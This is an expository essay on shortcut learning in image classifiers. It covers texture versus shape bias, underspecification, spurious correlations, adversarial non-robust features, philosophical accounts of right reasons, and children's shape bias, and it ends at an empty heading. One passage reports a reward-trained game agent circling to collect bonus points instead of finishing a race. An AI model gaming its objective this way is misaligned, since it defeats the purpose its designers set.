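# Who decides which features count as the right reasons for a model's judgment

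## Why training data do not say which feature a model should use

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". It can base the label on different properties of the picture, such as the animal's outline, the pattern of its coat, its colour, or even the sofa behind it. These usually occur together, so it is rarely obvious which of them a classifier depends on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) separated outline from texture. They used style transfer to combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin, producing a picture with the cat's contours and the elephant's wrinkled grey surface. People say it is a cat. The top three labels from ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%). For the original photograph, the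 network put 71.1% on tabby cat.

The single picture is enough to raise the problem, but researchers still disagree about how much can be learned from such pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of them are hard to recognise and mix the two cues unevenly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the general conclusion that these networks favour texture, while *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard networks still rely mostly on texture in a small test of the same type.

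A cue is a property of the thing in the picture that carries information about the answer. A feature is anything in the input that a model's output depends on, whether or not a person would recognise it as a cue. Shape means the contours and arrangement of an object's parts. Texture means a surface pattern, such as fur or bark, whose statistics are much the same across a region.

"Cat" is the right answer for a photograph of a real hairless cat because the animal is a cat, even though, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) points out, its wrinkly skin is more like an elephant's. The composite image, which combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, is not a photograph of a real animal, so no such fact settles the answer. Geirhos and colleagues told their human participants, "There is no right or wrong answer". If shape is still the proper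 basis for judging the picture, something outside the picture has to make it so. The obvious place to look is the training data, since people supplied the labels.

### How a classifier learns from labelled pictures

The best-known collection of labelled pictures is ImageNet, whose standard version holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. People chose those categories, 118 of which are breeds of dog, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says the reason for the exact choice is not entirely clear.

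A computer handles each picture as a grid of numbers. The classifier is a long formula that turns this grid into a probability for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest probability. Millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what the formula does. The weights start out random, and the training program compares each answer with the picture's label and adjusts them slightly to make the correct label more probable. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.

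The usual measure of how wrong an answer is is the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier puts on the correct label. A cat picture with 0.9 on "cat" has a loss of about 0.11, and one with 0.1 on "cat" has a loss of 2.30. The loss depends only on $p$, so a classifier that reaches 0.9 by using the ears has the same loss as one that reaches 0.9 by using the fur. After training, developers measure accuracy, the fraction of correct answers, on pictures they kept out of training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a set of clothing pictures with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Accuracy also does not depend on which features the classifier used to reach its answers.

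Most image classifiers follow one of two designs. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the picture. The early filters typically respond to edges and spots, and later layers combine those responses over larger and larger areas. A vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the picture into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16, and every layer, including the first, can combine information from all of them. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas a vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from examples and so needs more of them. When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers scored a few percentage points below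 convolutional networks of similar size, and they caught up or pulled ahead only after training on 14 to 300 million pictures.

Good accuracy on held-out pictures suggests only that a model will do well on more pictures of the same kind. A distribution shift occurs when the data a model is later used on differ from its training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten realistic cases, including tumour detection in a hospital that contributed no training data and animal recognition with newly placed camera traps. On its satellite pictures, a model that classifies land use was right 55.3% of the time for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, even though its training data included both regions.

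### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of elephants. Every cat has a cat's shape and fur, and every elephant has an elephant's shape and skin. A rule that sorts the photographs by shape makes no errors, and neither does a rule that sorts them by texture. Both rules also sort held-out photographs from the same source without error, and they would still be tied after a million more.

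The standard theory of learning cannot break it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give a lucid account of that theory, in which the quantity of interest is the true risk of a rule $h$,

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[h(X) \neq Y],$$

the probability that the rule mislabels a picture drawn at random from the same source $\mathcal{D}$ as the training pictures. If shape and texture always agree in $\mathcal{D}$, the true risk is zero for both rules. A theorem that guarantees low risk guarantees it for either.

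Shape alone and texture alone are two of the four rules that score perfectly on the training set. Two cues and two animals make four possible combinations. The training set fixes the answer for two of them, and a rule can give either answer for each of the other two.

| Rule | Cat shape, cat fur (in training) | Elephant shape, elephant skin (in training) | Cat shape, elephant skin (unseen) | Elephant shape, cat fur (unseen) |
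|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | cat | elephant | cat | elephant |
| Go by texture | cat | elephant | elephant | cat |
| "Cat" if either cue is a cat's | cat | elephant | cat | cat |
| "Cat" only if both cues are a cat's | cat | elephant | elephant | elephant |

The number of rules that fit the training data perfectly grows quickly with the number of animals. With $L$ animals, there are $L^2 - L$ unseen combinations of shape and texture, each of which could take any of $L$ labels, so $L^{L^2-L}$ rules fit. That is 729 rules for three animals and $10^{90}$ for ten. The shape rule and the texture rule give different answers only when the cues conflict, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Real collections are less tidy, and the texture rule would get a few hairless cats wrong, but there are not many of them.

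This situation, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere, is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues demonstrated it by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

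Better models have not eliminated the problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats this variation between seeds as a reason to demand stronger evidence before declaring one medical-imaging model better than another. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies the remedy, which is the smallest test that can decide between two models that agree on everything observed so far. One picture on which the shape rule and the texture rule disagree is enough to decide between them.

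### What breaks the tie

Training ends with one particular set of weights, so something other than the data must determine which feature the model uses. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980, in a passage quoted by Gordon and DesJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. "Bias" here means a tendency, not a fault or prejudice, as it does in "texture bias" and "shape bias". *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) explains that a central lesson of these theorems is that every procedure that learns from data alone must have some inductive bias.

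Scimeca, Oh and colleagues tested the two-rule example experimentally in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). They trained networks on pictures of simple geometric figures in which several cues, including colour and shape, each predicted the correct label perfectly, then tested them on pictures in which the cues disagreed. A plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour. When the experimenters scored the answers by colour, accuracy was near 100%. For the feed-forward network and the transformer, scoring by any other cue gave 33.3%, the accuracy expected from guessing among three classes. The ranking of cues barely changed across ten repetitions with different starting weights. In a similar test with photographs of faces, in which the cues were age, gender and ethnicity, the networks relied most on ethnicity.

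The built-in tendency may be strong for some choices, such as colour versus shape in a plain drawing, and weak for others, where the outcome depends on chance. That would explain how this stability is compatible with the results from the 50 copies of ResNet-50, where the seed made so much difference.

Networks can also represent other cues more strongly than texture. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained convolutional networks on artificial pictures in which two cues predicted the label equally well, then tested how easily a small additional classifier could decode each cue from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same before training. The test measures what a network represents, which can differ from what its answers depend on, but the result is still evidence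 against a general rule that networks rely on texture.

A popular explanation is that models favor simple features. Scimeca and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce a rule based on a simple cue because far more settings of the weights implement such a rule than one based on a complicated cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also consider the amount of data. On their account, learning behaves like compression and favors the rule with the shortest combined length of its description and the information still needed to get the labels right.

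Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and another 0.10 bits per picture to correct its errors, while an elaborate rule takes 1,000 bits and another 0.01 per picture (the numbers are invented). The simple rule needs fewer bits in total up to 10,000 pictures, and the elaborate rule needs fewer after that. More data can therefore make a network stop using a crude feature, though Marty and colleagues note that it can also make a network start using a complicated feature that is unreliable. Neither would happen with the cat-and-elephant collection, because both rules leave nothing to correct and the shorter one needs fewer bits for any number of photographs.

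Simplicity may well explain which rule training selects, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think it does not justify the selection. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a whole class of candidate rules to reliable performance on new data. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual rule that training selects, which no such theorem covers. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these explanations use the word "simplicity" in place of the justification the theorem used to provide.

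### Use, prediction and purpose

People arguing about the elephant-skinned cat easily confuse three questions: which feature a model uses, which feature best predicts the label, and which feature the model should use.

The feature a model relies on most may not be the one that best predicts the label in its training data. Experimenters can find out what a model uses by changing one cue and watching the output, but which feature predicts best depends on the data and can change when the data do. Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with one feature that matched the label 90% of the time and another that matched it less often, say 85%. They then made the less predictive feature easier to extract by amplifying it, up to 64 times in some runs. Networks with nonlinear units, which include practically all modern ones, relied on that feature more than a statistically optimal classifier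 would, and deeper networks did so even more. The effect also appeared in drawn pictures, where a convolutional network favoured the colour of the larger of two objects even when the colour of the smaller one was the better guide. A network's reliance on texture therefore does not show that texture is the most informative cue in its training data.

The feature that best predicts the labels need not be the one a model should use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was excellent evidence in those pictures, possibly better than anything visible in the skin, because the doctors may have known things the camera did not record. But a classifier meant to help with diagnosis will be used on lesions before anyone has marked them. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a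 feature like the ink that stands in for the intended feature, the one that the people who set the task want the model to rely on.

A rule that a model should use whatever predicts best where it will work settles the ink example. It works less well for the faces, because ethnicity might go on predicting a label well and many people would still object to its use. The rule also assumes that someone has already decided what counts as a correct label. For a cat-shaped purse made of elephant leather, a shop that sorts its stock by design wants the label "cat", while a customs officer searching for elephant products wants "elephant". Both could have trained their classifiers on the same 1,000 photographs.

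## What it means to be right for the right reason

The shop and the customs officer could agree about which feature a classifier relied on and still disagree about whether it was the right one. The word "reason" covers both questions. Someone who asks for the reason behind the answer "cat" may want to know what produced it, or whether anything in the picture makes it a good answer.

Philosophers have worked out this distinction mainly for human action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a normative reason favours or justifies an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer. A motivating reason is something that the person acting takes to favour the action and is guided by. In one of the entry's examples, Galahad is busy with a pointless activity that he mistakes for an effective way to reach an indefensible goal. His beliefs and desires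 explain what he does, but nothing justifies it. *Notes to Reasons for Action* also mentions a much looser sense, in which a reason is anything that explains something, as rust may be the reason a bridge fell.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner would ask for a sum, and Hans would tap out the answer with a hoof. He was usually correct, but as heise online's *Smart Hans effect* recounts, he got the answers by watching the person in front of him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, whose study appeared in 1907, used questioners who did not know the answers and, in other trials, blocked the horse's view of the questioner. Hans failed in both kinds of trial. Questioners had been unknowingly making a tiny head movement when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw it.

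Suppose the question is three plus four. The questioner's head movement explains why Hans stops at seven, but the answer is justified by the fact that three plus four is seven. That fact influenced Hans only through the questioner's movement.

It is less clear that Hans had a bad reason. *Explaining Reasons* analyses a normative reason for an action as an explanation of why the action would be good relative to some end. Hans's end was presumably the food his owner gave him for correct answers, so relative to that end the head movement was an excellent reason to stop tapping. It was a bad reason only relative to what his owner wanted to demonstrate. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had appeared to be distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which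 puzzled the experimenters because rats have poor colour vision.

### Whether a classifier has reasons

A person can also have a good reason and not use it. Epistemologists distinguish having a justification for a belief from basing the belief on that justification. For example, a radiologist might have a scan in front of her that plainly shows pneumonia, but diagnose pneumonia without looking at it. The cloudy patch on the scan gives her a justification, but she bases her belief on the fact that most patients from that ward have pneumonia.

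This distinction applies well to classifiers. A photograph of a cat on a sofa contains the ears, the fur and the outline, all of which support the label "cat". If the classifier's output depends only on the sofa, it doesn't use that evidence. The answer is right for the right reason only if the picture contains a good reason for the label and the output depends on it. Experimenters can test the dependence by altering the picture, much as Pfungst blocked the horse's view, but they can't use this method to find out what makes a reason good.

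A classifier has reasons in the loose sense that something explains each of its answers. Buckner (2021), in *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, uses a somewhat richer notion, separating explanatory rationality (the evidence or grounds a system acted on) from justificatory rationality (whether its decision was correct or deserves trust). A motivating reason in the full sense requires more, because the agent has to take something to count in favour of its answer. ResNet-50 has weights that turn pixels into probabilities, but it is hard to find anything in it that amounts to regarding ears as evidence of a cat. The weights give ears their influence because ears went with the label "cat" in training, which might be said to fill the gap, but that process stops when training stops. A person who learns that the ears in a picture belong to a costume will no longer count them as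 evidence, whereas a trained image classifier has no way to use that information.

The normative question is whether the feature that produced a label gives the people who rely on that label a good reason to accept it. The answer doesn't depend on whether the model itself has reasons. A nurse can have good or bad reasons to trust a thermometer's reading, even though the thermometer has no reasons for it.

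Systems that can state their reasons need the same scrutiny. Buckner describes a program that played the video game Frogger and gave explanations for its moves, adapted from what human players had said in similar situations. Those explanations had no direct causal link to the moves, and people preferred them to more accurate ones. Human explanations have a related weakness. In experiments on "choice blindness", the experimenter hands people an option they did not choose and asks why they chose it, and most readily give reasons.

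### Shortcuts and the intended solution

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by elimination. They start with all possible decision rules and keep those that correctly label both the training pictures and held-out pictures from the same source. Shortcuts are the remaining rules that fail on pictures that differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution still works on those pictures.

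One example is a set of pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so at least three features can be used to sort the pictures perfectly: shape, number of white pixels and location. A small fully connected network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance on new pictures in which location was unrelated to shape. A convolutional network could not have made the same mistake, because its filters respond the same way wherever an object appears.

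The definition works only if someone has already chosen the new pictures. Suppose an engineer had assembled the same collection to teach a network which diagonal an object lies on, and had used stars and moons only because they were available. The engineer would test the network with new objects in the old corners. The location rule would pass and the shape rule would fail, so shape would now be the shortcut, even though the training data and the network were the same. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations.

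The definition by elimination also conflates failing on new data with being unintended, though a feature can have one property without the other. A network that recognises zebras only by their stripes might pass every photographic test its makers think of, even if they wanted it to learn the animal's build. Under this definition, the stripes are not a shortcut until someone finds a test that the network fails. Many researchers would already call them one, because they apply the word to any unintended feature that yields right answers.

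### The causal definition of a spurious feature

Statistics seems to define spurious correlation without reference to anyone's intentions. Two things are spuriously correlated if neither causes the other and they vary together by coincidence or because a third thing causes both. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and bright nights, which both follow the phases of the moon. Holding back the tide would not darken the night, but a model could still predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, so a spurious correlation can be stable and useful.

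The definition compares observing with intervening. Let $A$ be a feature and $Y$ the label. $P(Y \mid A=a)$ is the probability of the label among cases that happen to have the feature value $a$. $P(Y \mid do(A=a))$ is the probability of the label after someone sets the feature to $a$ by hand and leaves everything else to take its course. The feature is spurious if

$$P(Y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y \mid A=a') \quad \text{for some } a, a',$$

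$$\text{but} \quad P(Y \mid do(A=a)) = P(Y \mid do(A=a')) \quad \text{for all } a, a'.$$

In a 2018 chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, which Bell and Wang also discuss, a network meant to detect pneumonia learned to detect the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of each scan. The marker's position differs slightly between hospitals, so the network could use it to identify the hospital and thus how common pneumonia was there. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, with 400 cases of pneumonia at one and 100 at the other (the numbers are invented). The probability of pneumonia is 40% given the first hospital's marker and 10% given the second's. If someone assigns the markers at random, the probability is 25% for both, because the marker's position has no effect on whether a patient has pneumonia.

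The definition rejects too many features, because in recognition tasks visible features are usually effects of the thing being recognized and rarely its causes. Erasing the cloudy patch from an X-ray does not cure the patient, so the definition counts the patch as spurious, just like the marker. It also counts a zebra's stripes as spurious, because dyeing the zebra brown does not turn it into another animal.

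One could fix the definition by asking whether the condition named by the label causes the feature. This test correctly accepts the patch, which pneumonia causes, and rejects the marker, which it doesn't. But cancer also causes the surgical ink around a lesion, because it leads a doctor to draw it, and a diagnostic classifier should not use the ink. Another option is to let $Y$ stand for the answer a person would give on seeing the picture. Editing out the patch would change a radiologist's answer, while moving the marker would not. This makes the definition usable, but it leaves the decision to human judgment, which the causal definition was meant to avoid.

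*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, has a similar difficulty. It formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. But an attribute that accompanies the label throughout the training set does predict it there, so "non-predictive" has to refer to some other set of pictures, or to a judgment about what ought to count.

### Four standards

Researchers seldom use the causal definition. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, and only 12 (4%) described the problem in causal terms. The others objected to features on four grounds, often more than one. The most common was that the correlation does not generalise (126 papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (104), harm (80) and difference from human judgment (53). Bell and Wang do not consider this list complete. The counts cover only the reasons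 researchers gave in print, which may differ from their actual motives, but they show that no single standard is in general use.

A feature is irrelevant if it has nothing to do with what makes the label true. This is probably what most people mean when they say that a classifier should look at the cow and ignore the grass. This definition depends on what we decide the label covers. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a fish, labelled "tench". ImageNet has categories for tench, sturgeon and scuba diver but none for anglers, so the angler counts as background. Features of the object itself can also be classed as irrelevant. Some researchers include texture among the "non-essential" features, along with backgrounds, even though texture can be part of the object, as a zebra's stripes are.

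The standard of generalisation rules out any feature whose link with the label breaks under a distribution shift. This standard has the advantage of being measurable, but every correlation breaks under some imaginable shift, so requiring features to survive all shifts would rule out every feature. Someone has to say which shifts matter, since a feature may survive a move to another city and fail on another continent. Bell and Wang point out that these papers rarely specify which shifts matter.

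Under the standard of human likeness, a feature is wrong if people would not use it for the same task. Geirhos and colleagues appeal to this standard when they argue that a rule based on texture alone fails to capture object recognition in the human sense. They also limit it, noting that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), an article about judging the abilities of language models, warns that people anxious not to humanise machines can make the opposite error of treating every difference from humans as a fault. The article quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Experiments can show how a classifier's method differs from a person's, but showing that the difference is a defect takes a further argument.

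People object to a feature as harmful either because using it does damage or because it is a protected trait, such as sex or race, which the law in some settings forbids decision-makers to use whether or not it does damage. For example, abusive posts mention minority groups more often than other posts do, and a filter that learns this will also block innocent posts in which people mention their own identity. In CelebA, a popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so classifiers of hair colour tend to pick up gender. Bell and Wang think this is unlikely to cause much harm, yet researchers treat it as a standard case of a spurious correlation.

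### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The standards are hardest to apply to features that predict labels well but that people cannot perceive. Researchers discovered such features through adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to make a classifier answer wrongly. In the best-known case, a network that had recognised a panda labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people could see no difference. Researchers at first thought such errors were a sign that networks had memorised random noise in their training pictures.

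Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the alterations act on patterns that really do predict the label. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

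$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho,$$

which means that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set of small changes $\Delta(x)$. In symbols, for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and not the second.

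A feature can be both informative and invisible. In an invented example, pictures have 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than the overall mean if the picture shows a cat and 0.02 units darker if it shows a dog. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing from one pixel gives 50.8% accuracy, while guessing from the sum of all the pixels gives 97.7%. If an adversary darkens every pixel of the cat pictures by 0.04 units and brightens every pixel of the dog pictures by the same amount, accuracy using the sum falls to 2.3%, even though the change is tiny compared with the random variation.

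Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such features by altering each training picture imperceptibly so that an existing network assigned it to a wrong class, then labeling it with that class. A picture that looks like a dog to people might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time when the researchers had chosen the wrong classes at random. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%.

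In a harder version, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on a reduced version of ImageNet, so it must have learned from something other than what people see in the pictures.

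Several researchers repeated the experiments and qualified the conclusion. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that visible features could explain a good part of the accuracy in the random version, but found no such leak in the harder one. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and cannot teach a new network anything useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just faults of one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have more than one source. Their claim requires only that useful non-robust features exist, and the harder experiment supports it well.

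"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also argues that a tail or an ear is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". On this view, people see the alterations that fool a classifier as tricks because people decide which changes to a picture shouldn't matter.

### Artefacts and real properties

A pattern can predict a label without being a property of the thing in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate over whether these patterns are signal or noise leaves out a third possibility, that they are artefacts. An artefact is a systematic pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light sources are, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest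 where the flickering sunlight reliably brought on the visual disturbance of a migraine, so the disturbance perfectly predicted the forest even though it was not part of it.

The patterns might equally be real properties that people cannot detect. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to a person may look vivid to another bird. Buckner would count those extra colours as real. He speculates that networks may have a similar advantage in predicting how proteins fold, because the useful patterns could be spread over a whole molecule in a way no person can grasp.

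Buckner connects the question with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", just as the cat and elephant photographs fit the texture rule as well as the shape rule. Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in our practices, which might be a historical accident. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of similarity around features that helped our ancestors survive. That gives people some reason to trust the features they notice naturally but, as Buckner observes, no reason to think that other features are useless. Quine also expected mature sciences to outgrow the ordinary sense of similarity.

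One of Buckner's proposals that could help tell artefacts from real properties is to train many kinds of networks on the same data and see whether the same pattern turns up. Ilyas and colleagues' patterns do fairly well on this test, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool others of different design. But those networks all learned from labelled pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) extends the comparison to self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from pictures without labels, and concludes that the patterns are not real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, the packing of many features into the same neurons. If that is correct, some of the patterns are more like artefacts than real properties of the things pictured.

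The other proposal is to test whether a pattern is an artefact by intervening. Migraine medicine removes the visual disturbance but leaves the forest as it was, which shows that the disturbance wasn't part of the forest. If changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, the pattern would be more than an artefact. Buckner concedes that this test may be too strict for some sciences. It is certainly too strict for most picture labels, for the same reason that the causal definition excludes stripes and cloudy patches.

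Even with a perfect test for artefacts, people would still have to decide which features to use. Whether to rely on an artefact depends on the task and on knowing where the artefact comes from. Buckner gives the example of a standard method for approximating signals, which overshoots wherever the signal jumps. In a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot helps to mark the phases of each beat, so it might be useful for measuring the heart's rhythm. But someone calibrating a pacemaker could make a serious mistake by reading the overshoot as the heart's voltage.

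### Where the standards disagree

The table applies the four standards to five features. The fourth row covers a hypothetical case in which a company trains a classifier on its past hiring decisions and an applicant's sex predicts those decisions. Amazon's screening tool is a real example. It marked down women's résumés because most of the résumés in its training data came from men.

| Feature | Relevance | Generalisation | Human likeness | Harm |
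|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass behind cows | Fails: grass is no part of a cow | Fails for a cow on a beach, passes for a camera fixed on one pasture | Mostly fails: people use context but can do without it | Usually passes |
| Hospital's marker on an X-ray | Fails: the marker is no sign of disease | Fails at a new hospital | Fails: a radiologist would examine the lungs | Fails: patients may get wrong diagnoses |
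| Zebra's stripes | Passes, unless texture is inessential | Passes for most photographs, fails for zebra-print sofas | Passes | Passes |
| Applicant's sex | Fails if the label means "able", passes if it means "hired" | Passes while employers keep their habits | Passes: many people have used it | Fails |
| Imperceptible patterns | Disputed: real property or artefact | Passes on ordinary pictures, fails on deliberately altered ones | Fails: people cannot see them | Passes unless someone exploits them |

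Only the hospital marker fails on every count, which may be why authors cite it so often. Yet even the marker provides some legitimate evidence, because it partly reflects how common the disease is among that hospital's patients. Doctors consider that rate too, and a model that received it as a separate, explicit input would raise fewer objections.

The applicant's sex is the most awkward case for the standard of human likeness. People have long judged applicants by sex, so a classifier that reproduced their prejudice would meet the standard, while one that used a sound measure nobody had thought of would fail it. Imperceptible patterns raise a different problem, because the standard rules them out whether or not they are real properties of the animal. The standard is most plausible where people are already good at the task and have no objection to how they do it, as in telling zebras from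 horses.

The choice of standard also changes what a developer should do about a bad feature. If grass is a bad feature only because it fails to generalise, training on photographs of cows on beaches and in car parks will fix the problem, and a camera that stays in one pasture needs no fix. If grass is bad because it is irrelevant, the pasture camera needs fixing too, even though it never makes a mistake. For the applicant's sex, more data of the same kind could make things worse by confirming that the correlation is real.

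Relevance comes closest to the ordinary idea of a right reason, but the hiring example shows how much it depends on the wording of the label. The same spreadsheet column can be labeled "hired" or "able". The company that trains the classifier probably has data on who was hired but wants to predict who is able.

### Whether the network is cheating

Researchers often describe shortcuts as a kind of dishonesty, as in the subtitle of The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, "How Neural Networks Love to Cheat". The essay defines a shortcut more mildly, as something that does well on a typical test but fails under other circumstances, revealing "a mismatch with our intentions". Cheating means breaking a rule, and nobody gave the network a rule against judging stars and moons by their location. The training objective, as Ilyas and colleagues stress, treats all predictive features alike.

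In the 2021 article, Buckner defends networks against a related charge about programs trained by reward. One such program was supposed to win a boat race in a video game, but it steered in tight circles instead because it could keep raising its score by collecting bonus items there forever. People do the same when a game allows it. Players of *Fallout 4* found that they could gain experience points by building and dismantling statues, and some kept at it for twelve hours until they had filled a town. The designers change the game in such cases, and nobody concludes that the players are incapable of real learning.

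This is a good reply to the charge of cheating, and it also fits Hans and the rats, but it doesn't justify relying on the feature. A patient at a new hospital whose pneumonia the network missed is no better off because the network followed its objective faithfully. The reply moves the fault to the people who set the objective, who then have to add what they left out to the training, for instance by penalising unwanted features. With stars and moons, they can state what they left out in a sentence. Geirhos and colleagues think that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why developers teach by example. But the examples left the choice between shape and texture open.

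## The shape preference in children and how it varies

A child learning to talk faces the same difficulty as a classifier, but with far fewer examples. When someone holds up a plastic cup and says "cup", the word could refer to the whole object, its handle, its colour or the plastic. W. V. Quine made the problem famous with the example of a speaker of an unknown language who points to a rabbit and says "gavagai", which might mean "rabbit" but also "animal", "dinner" or "undetached rabbit parts". Children often apply a word correctly after hearing it for a single object, before they have enough examples to rule out every alternative.

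When English-speaking children learn a new noun, they mostly extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same material, colour or size. Psychologists have measured this shape bias in several languages and tried to produce it by training, so there is evidence about whether people would prefer shape whatever their upbringing.

### One new object and one new word

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published the experiment that gave the bias its name. A researcher showed a child a roughly U-shaped wooden object and called it "a dax", a made-up word. According to Scientific American, the researcher then brought out seven other toys. Some had the dax's shape but were larger or smaller, some were made of cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some matched the dax in size and texture but had a different shape. Sometimes the researcher held up one toy and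 asked whether it was a dax, and sometimes the researcher held up two and asked which one was.

Two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all extended the word to toys of the same shape, whatever their texture or size, according to the summary of a later research grant on Grantome. When researchers left out the word and asked children to pick another toy that "goes with" the first, the children didn't favor shape. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, some of whom did the early work, concede in their 2019 review, *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, that the original samples were too small by today's standards. They consider the effect robust after thirty years of further experiments.

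Many later experiments use a stricter version of the task. The child sees an object called a "dax" and three others, one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in material, and has to pick the other dax. A child who guesses will pick the shape match a third of the time. As with the picture of the cat with an elephant's skin, there is no correct answer until somebody decides what "dax" means.

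The task is a weak measure of how well a child sees shape. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that because the objects are simple and the shape match is exact, the child does not have to analyse an object into parts or work out how they fit together. She does have to know that the name probably depends on shape. Recognising familiar things is a different skill and develops differently. Around their first birthday, children rely heavily on the local shape of telltale parts, such as a duck's bill, a cat's whiskers or a car's wheels. They learn to use an object's overall three-dimensional shape closer to age two.

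### Teaching the preference early

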